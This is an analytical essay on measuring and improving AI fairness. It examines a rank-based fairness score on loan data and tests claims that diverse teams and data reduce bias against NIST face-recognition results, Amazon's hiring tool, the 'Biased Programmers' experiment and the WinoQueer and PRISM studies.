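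They first tested the fairness score, RGF, on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, about 10% of them in a minority group, and deliberately made the predictions for the minority less accurate. For logistic regression, the minority's average error rose from 0.052 to 0.110, and RGF rose from 0.59 to 0.72. The unfair version got the better fairness score with all four types of model. A small group normally contributes little of the total error, so making its predictions worse brought its contribution closer to the majority's.

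Atif and Giudici report this and add a permutation test to correct for it. The test subtracts the gap that unequal group sizes would produce on their own, then shuffles the group labels 2,000 times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. It distinguished the fair and unfair versions for every model. Anyone who uses RGF on unequal groups needs the test, because the score alone can mislead badly.

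They then used 446,902 mortgage applications from New York State in 2017. None of the four models had access to the applicant's race, but the test rejected fairness for all of them, and no shuffle matched the real gap. The test set had about 134,000 applications, enough to detect even a small difference, so the result shows that a gap exists but not that it is large. Removing the purpose of the loan from the data improved RGF the most, but it clearly reduced accuracy and the gap remained.

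Random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, had the highest RGF on these data, but its decision rates for the two groups differed by 21 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for logistic regression. If the paper's ratios and differences both refer to refusals, as they appear to, random forest refused about 30% of one group and 51% of the other. Logistic regression refused 0.1% and 1.6%, so its gap was small mainly because it refused almost nobody. RGF measures how evenly a model spreads its errors and gives very little information about who gets a mortgage. France's financial supervisor, ACPR (2026), treats the choice of metrics and thresholds as part of an institution's overall responsibility, involving "strategic choices and trade-offs".

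### Risks without a natural order

Loans suit this method because a lender can check and rank their outcomes. Several of the risks in SAFE-HAI have no such outcome. Differential privacy, for example, is measured by epsilon, which isn't based on ranking. Giudici and Raffinetti use "sustainability" to mean resilience to extreme events and cyberattacks, so a good sustainability score doesn't measure how much electricity a model uses.

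Averaging is especially unsuited to human rights, because accurate predictions for a million people do not make up for one person's unlawful detention. In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues recommend using established international human rights standards and adapting risk assessment to AI. A written rubric could do this better than a formula if it makes certain violations an automatic failure.

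RGR and RGA can be used with text as long as the output is simple. In his slides, Giudici tests software that makes decisions about some 68,000 consumer claims. He removes or replaces more and more words and recalculates RGR. A chatbot's answers can't be ranked this way until somebody rates them. RGA could then measure how well a model predicts the ratings, but it would not account for anything the raters missed.

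Sokolov and colleagues extend the scores to AI agents with a simulation of 1,000 episodes, 492 of which contained faults. One check determines whether the agent may act, and a second confirms afterwards that the action matched the permission. The statistical models for the two stages scored 0.937 and 0.862, and their product is 0.808 (95% interval 0.768 to 0.847). The agent may proceed if the pass mark is 0.75, because the whole interval is above it. A pass mark of 0.80 falls inside the interval, so the decision goes to a higher level. Treating the two checks as independent would have made the interval 11% too narrow.

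The simulated faults came from a list of sixteen known types, and the models used nine clean features at each stage, such as the payment amount and the tool requested. An agent on the live web, like the one that sent Philadelphia police a false tip, can fail in ways that are not on such a list.

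## Would more diverse teams and data make AI fairer?

Before a fault can go on a list of things to test, somebody has to think of it. Duke's argument for diversity is largely about who does that thinking. She gave most of its steps in her interview with The Record, apparently in early 2024:

1. Mostly white men build AI.
2. People lean towards those who look and sound like them, so these teams leave others out of their datasets without meaning any harm.
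3. Diverse data is expensive, and companies don't expect to earn the money back.
4. Software trained on unrepresentative data works worse for the people missing from it.
5. More diverse teams and more diverse data would therefore make AI fairer.

The conclusion combines two remedies, diverse teams and representative data, but a company could adopt either without the other. An all-male team can buy a representative dataset, for example, while a bad dataset can be passed on to a very mixed team.

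### Who builds AI?

Duke said that the teams developing AI are "literally 90% white men", which is too high as an average. Carter's *Diverse AI Inspires at its Scottish Launch Event* cites McKinsey's 2022 survey, in which 27% of people on these teams were women and 25% belonged to racial or ethnic minorities. If both percentages describe the same workforce, white men made up between 48% and 73% of it, depending on how many of the minority staff were women.

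Newer figures for women are no more encouraging. The UK government's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025 report* found that women hold 20% of AI roles, down four percentage points from 2020. Allwork.Space reports LinkedIn data showing that women took 26% of the US AI jobs filled in 2025, compared with 50% of other jobs. HR Brew's *Women hold just 1 in 4 AI roles, LinkedIn finds* adds that women hold 13% of executive posts at AI companies in 27 countries. The WomenTech Network gives a higher figure, 34.3% of American AI professionals on LinkedIn, which it attributes to Stanford's AI Index. That figure counts people already in the field, not new hires.

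A single team can also be less diverse than the average suggests. In 2020 the UK government found that 27% of the surveyed firms' workforce came from ethnic minorities, yet 40% of the firms had no minority staff in AI roles and 53% had no women in them. The median team had four people. If a firm picked four people at random from a workforce that was 24% female, it would pick no women about a third of the time (0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33). Duke's number is wrong, but many teams do have no one from the groups she is worried about.

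### What happened with Amazon's hiring tool and Alexa

Duke uses two Amazon products to show how little changed between 2018 and 2023. She told The Record that the company's hiring tool always dropped women's CVs because Amazon had trained it on "male college data". Dastin (2018) reports in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that Amazon trained the tool on ten years of CVs sent to the company, mostly by men. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, but Dastin doesn't report that it rejected every woman.

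The dates also differ, since the public found out in 2018, but Amazon began the project in 2014, knew about the bias by 2015 and had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

This is good evidence that skewed data can produce a skewed model. It doesn't show whether the team's makeup mattered, because Dastin doesn't describe the makeup of the dozen or so people in Edinburgh who built the tool. It is also unclear whether a simple correction would have worked. Amazon's engineers made the models neutral towards the particular terms they had found, but couldn't be sure the models wouldn't discriminate in some other way.

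In Duke's second story, someone asked Alexa who was playing in the 2023 Women's World Cup final and Alexa replied that there was no match. The BBC's *'Sexist' Amazon Alexa didn't answer Lionesses question* gives a slightly different version, in which Joanne Rodda, an academic, asked for the result of that day's England–Australia semi-final. When she added the word "women's", Alexa gave the right answer.

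So Alexa could find the result but took "football" to mean men's football. More data about the women's game wouldn't obviously have fixed this, but a tester who followed it might well have caught the mistake. The story supports Duke's point about teams better than her point about data. Amazon said it had corrected the error, but Rodda then found that Alexa couldn't give Arsenal women's fixtures even when she asked specifically for them, which looks more like missing data.

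### Has face recognition become fairer since 2019?

Duke's estimate that bias in face recognition has improved by no more than 5% is easier to check, because NIST, the US standards institute, has kept testing the algorithms. Its 2019 study covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18.27 million photographs. A false positive, where the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people, is the error most likely to get an innocent person arrested. When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces.

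The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* analyses NIST's results from March 2025. Among the ten best systems, the false positive rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times that for Eastern Europeans. The rate for women was 4.6 times that for men. With the top system, West African women over 65 had 358 times as many false positives as Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, although ratios between such narrow groups are noisy.

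Police usually search a whole database instead of comparing two photographs. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives examples of such searches. In one, false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for East European women. In the example with the smallest gap, the difference was no more than threefold. The test database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which creates more chances for a false match, but that imbalance is far too small to explain a 200-fold gap.

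Subtracting the 2025 ratios from the 2019 ones would be misleading because they cover different groups and different selections of software. The Federation of American Scientists made a fairer comparison by following eight companies over time. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing narrowed their gaps by region of birth, sex and age, SenseTime's gaps grew, and the other four had mixed results. Duke was right that the problem persists but wrong to call the change unmeasurable, although no single percentage can describe it across the industry because some companies improved and others got worse.

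Overall accuracy also matters. If the error rates for two groups fall from 4% and 2% to 2% and 1%, the first group's rate is still twice the second's, but half as many people are affected by a mistake.

### How much of the gap comes from the data?

In 2019 NIST found no dramatic difference in false positives between Asian and white faces for some face recognition algorithms developed in Asia. Patrick Grother, the study's lead author, called this an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help, though NIST hadn't investigated causes. Developers in Asia and the US probably differ in both their staff and their training photographs, so comparing their algorithms can't separate the effect of the staff from that of the data.

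The 2018 study *Gender Shades* showed that software for guessing a person's gender did much worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. Microsoft then balanced its datasets and quickly improved its results for Black women. But someone first had to look for the problem, and the researchers who did, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, are both Black women.

Balancing the data doesn't always work well. The Federation of American Scientists describes experiments in which balanced data failed to produce equal performance, and some in which more skewed data gave fairer results. One dataset had equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures. Lighting and hairstyles may matter too. Extreme imbalance clearly does harm, but companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of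 today's gap in performance comes from imbalance.

Some of the harm would remain even if the software were equally accurate for all groups. In the Robert Williams case, police relied on a poor, shadowed image and never checked his alibi. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, so residents there would have faced more false accusations even if the error rates had been equal.

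### Biased programmers or biased data?

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, used a randomised experiment to try to separate the effect of who builds an algorithm from the effect of the data it is trained on. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them attending a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers, to each build an algorithm that predicted people's maths scores from the biographical details in a job application. The researchers then tested each algorithm on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew. They also tested the algorithms on pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

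One group of engineers received training data from an unrepresentative sample, and another received representative data. Two more groups received the unrepresentative data, one with a reminder that algorithms can be biased and the other with the same reminder plus a plain-language guide to correcting the sample.

Bad data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing random variation rather than bias. Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most didn't understand it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

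Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code. VentureBeat's article also reports that individuals were more or less equally biased, although its headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, suggests otherwise.

The difference lay in how their mistakes overlapped. Two men's errors were more likely to be correlated with each other, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave a better result than averaging two men's. If two algorithms have random errors of the same variance V and a correlation of ρ, their average has an error variance of

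V × (1 + ρ) / 2

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes a quarter of the variance, and with no correlation it removes half. This gives mixed teams an advantage in accuracy, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that both algorithms share. If both underestimate women by five points, their average does too.

The experiment did not really test Duke's own explanation. She thinks homogeneous teams assemble poor datasets, but the researchers gave these engineers their data. The "teams" were averages that the researchers calculated afterwards, so nobody could point out to a colleague that a group was missing. Only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, too few to reveal much about them. The experiment does undermine the cruder hope that a company can get fairer code by hiring a few women or minority engineers and giving them the same data.

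In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026), de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes drew on 25 interviews with software professionals from four AI teams at a company in Brazil and Portugal. They identified six benefits of diverse teams, including spotting bias, bringing empathy to the work and broadening how people approach problems. In *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), practitioners also named homogeneous teams as a warning sign of bias, along with data that leaves out groups of users.

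These accounts make Duke's explanation more plausible because the people doing the work recognise it. But they are opinions, and neither study shows that the finished systems treated people more equally. A much better test would be to have mixed and homogeneous teams build datasets on the same budget, then compare the errors of models trained on them.

### Asking the people affected

A company can also learn from people it doesn't employ. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ people which stereotypes had harmed them, and used the answers to create a benchmark of 45,540 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ identity, and the other applies the same words to straight or cisgender people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a language model rates the LGBTQ+ version as more likely, so an unbiased model would score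 50.

The models the researchers tested, which are now old, generally showed considerable bias. The survey was most useful for working out what to test for. Some earlier benchmarks had assumed that every group within the LGBTQ+ community faces the same stereotypes.

Felkner and colleagues then trained models further on about 4.1 million sentences from either news articles about LGBTQ+ issues or tweets. Both reduced the bias, but the tweets reduced it more, which the researchers attributed to community members having written them. The experiment shows that the choice of text matters, but it doesn't establish that the writers' identity does, because the researchers found the tweets partly through hashtags that people used to oppose anti-trans laws. They were therefore also selecting for supportive opinions, and allies may have written many of the tweets.

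Who rates a model's answers also matters. *How we can better align Large Language Models with diverse humans* (Kirk and Hale, 2024) describes PRISM, a project in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to more than 20 language models and rated over 68,000 of their answers. American and European participants ranked the models differently, so a company that relies on American raters may choose a model that Europeans like less. Such narrow recruitment is common. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 study of Mechanical Turk, a large platform for annotation work, in which 75% of the annotators were from the United States.

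PRISM is good evidence that the choice of people who give feedback affects the result. A company that recruits more widely must still decide what to do when those people disagree. If it averages their ratings, the largest group will dominate. A popular answer can also be unfair, since most raters may approve of something that demeans a minority.

### Can synthetic data make diversity cheaper?

Duke told The Record that including people from the Global South means going there, taking photographs and learning how to represent their cultures. Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) confirm how much effort this takes in *The Human Labour of Data Work*, which describes how they built a dataset of dishes from around the world with the help of local communities. They had to earn people's trust, make it easy to take part and understand what the food meant to those who contributed it. Much of the burden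 fell on the communities, who could either do the work or stay out of the data. Mihalcea and colleagues are more optimistic about how much data is needed, citing research in which even small amounts of diverse data improved performance.

Companies don't publish calculations of whether they will recover the cost, so their expectations are harder to establish. Microsoft's reaction to *Gender Shades* suggests that bad publicity can make the expense worthwhile. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that NIST's tests had helped his company find and reduce racial gaps. Duke's argument about cost is probably strongest for groups that no public test covers.

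She suggests synthetic (artificially generated) data as a partial remedy. A developer would start with a sample of real photographs and generate more pictures of people from different cultures. Duke expects this to save some money, though she calls it "still a bit cost heavy", and she likes the control it gives developers. She has a point about control, since a generator could have made all the faces in that balanced dataset the same size.

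One objection is that a generator learns from data with the same gaps. Hall and colleagues report that image generators often misrepresent marginalised groups or leave them out, partly because of the web data used to train the generators. Tools for filtering that data tend to remove even more material from these groups. Mihalcea and colleagues describe a similar problem with labels, where models trained from a Western perspective pass on their biases when they label new data.

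Neither paper measured how synthetic faces affect a face recognition system, so the size of the problem there is uncertain. But a generator cannot add information that was missing from its training data. Ten thousand variations on photographs of fifty people from Lagos would add many new poses and lighting conditions, but very little information about how other people in Lagos look. Synthetic data is therefore better for adding missing conditions, such as poses and lighting, than for representing people missing from the data. It is also very useful for testing, as with the pairs of candidates whom Cowgill and colleagues made identical except for gender.

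### Diverse AI and the right to a career

Duke and Steph Wright were the UK and Scotland leads of Women in AI, a non-profit think tank, but left because they wanted to promote more than gender diversity. They launched Diverse AI in London on 21 June 2023 and in Edinburgh a week later. Carter describes it as a volunteer-led organisation with free membership, whose community work began with LGBTQ+ students. It also wanted to support people outside technical jobs, such as product managers and marketing staff.

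By 2024, according to BusinessCloud, Diverse AI had over 250 members, ran education programmes and events, and was about to start a free AI workshop sponsored by Salesforce. It had also begun a research project to create a benchmark for large language models and a dataset that would amplify the voices of marginalised communities. WinoQueer shows that such a project can produce something useful. Diverse AI doesn't appear to have published its benchmark, although a small volunteer project could easily go unnoticed. In July 2026, Duke's profile on the teaching site Maven still described the organisation as working through "research, education and communities", but gave no recent results.

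Much of this work is worth doing even if it doesn't make models fairer, because any unfair barriers that keep people out of AI jobs are an injustice in themselves. Wright told BusinessCloud that talented young people may avoid AI because they see it as a field for the "white hoodie tech bro", and Diverse AI wants to show them that it is a realistic career. It can also be a well-paid one. Allwork.Space puts typical advertised pay in the United States at about $177,000 for AI roles, compared with $80,000 for others.

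This argument needs its own evidence, because unequal numbers alone don't show that anyone has been treated unfairly. Getting people into the field may also not be enough. The Women in Tech Taskforce reports that in British technology as a whole, ethnic minorities make up 25% of employees, compared with 19% nationally, but only 14% of those in senior roles.

Keeping the two arguments separate also protects the people Diverse AI wants to help. A company that hires a Black engineer to make its models fairer may decide the hire has failed if the bias remains, even though the engineer had no control over the data. Someone hired for their skill shouldn't have to fix the company's bias problem to justify being there.
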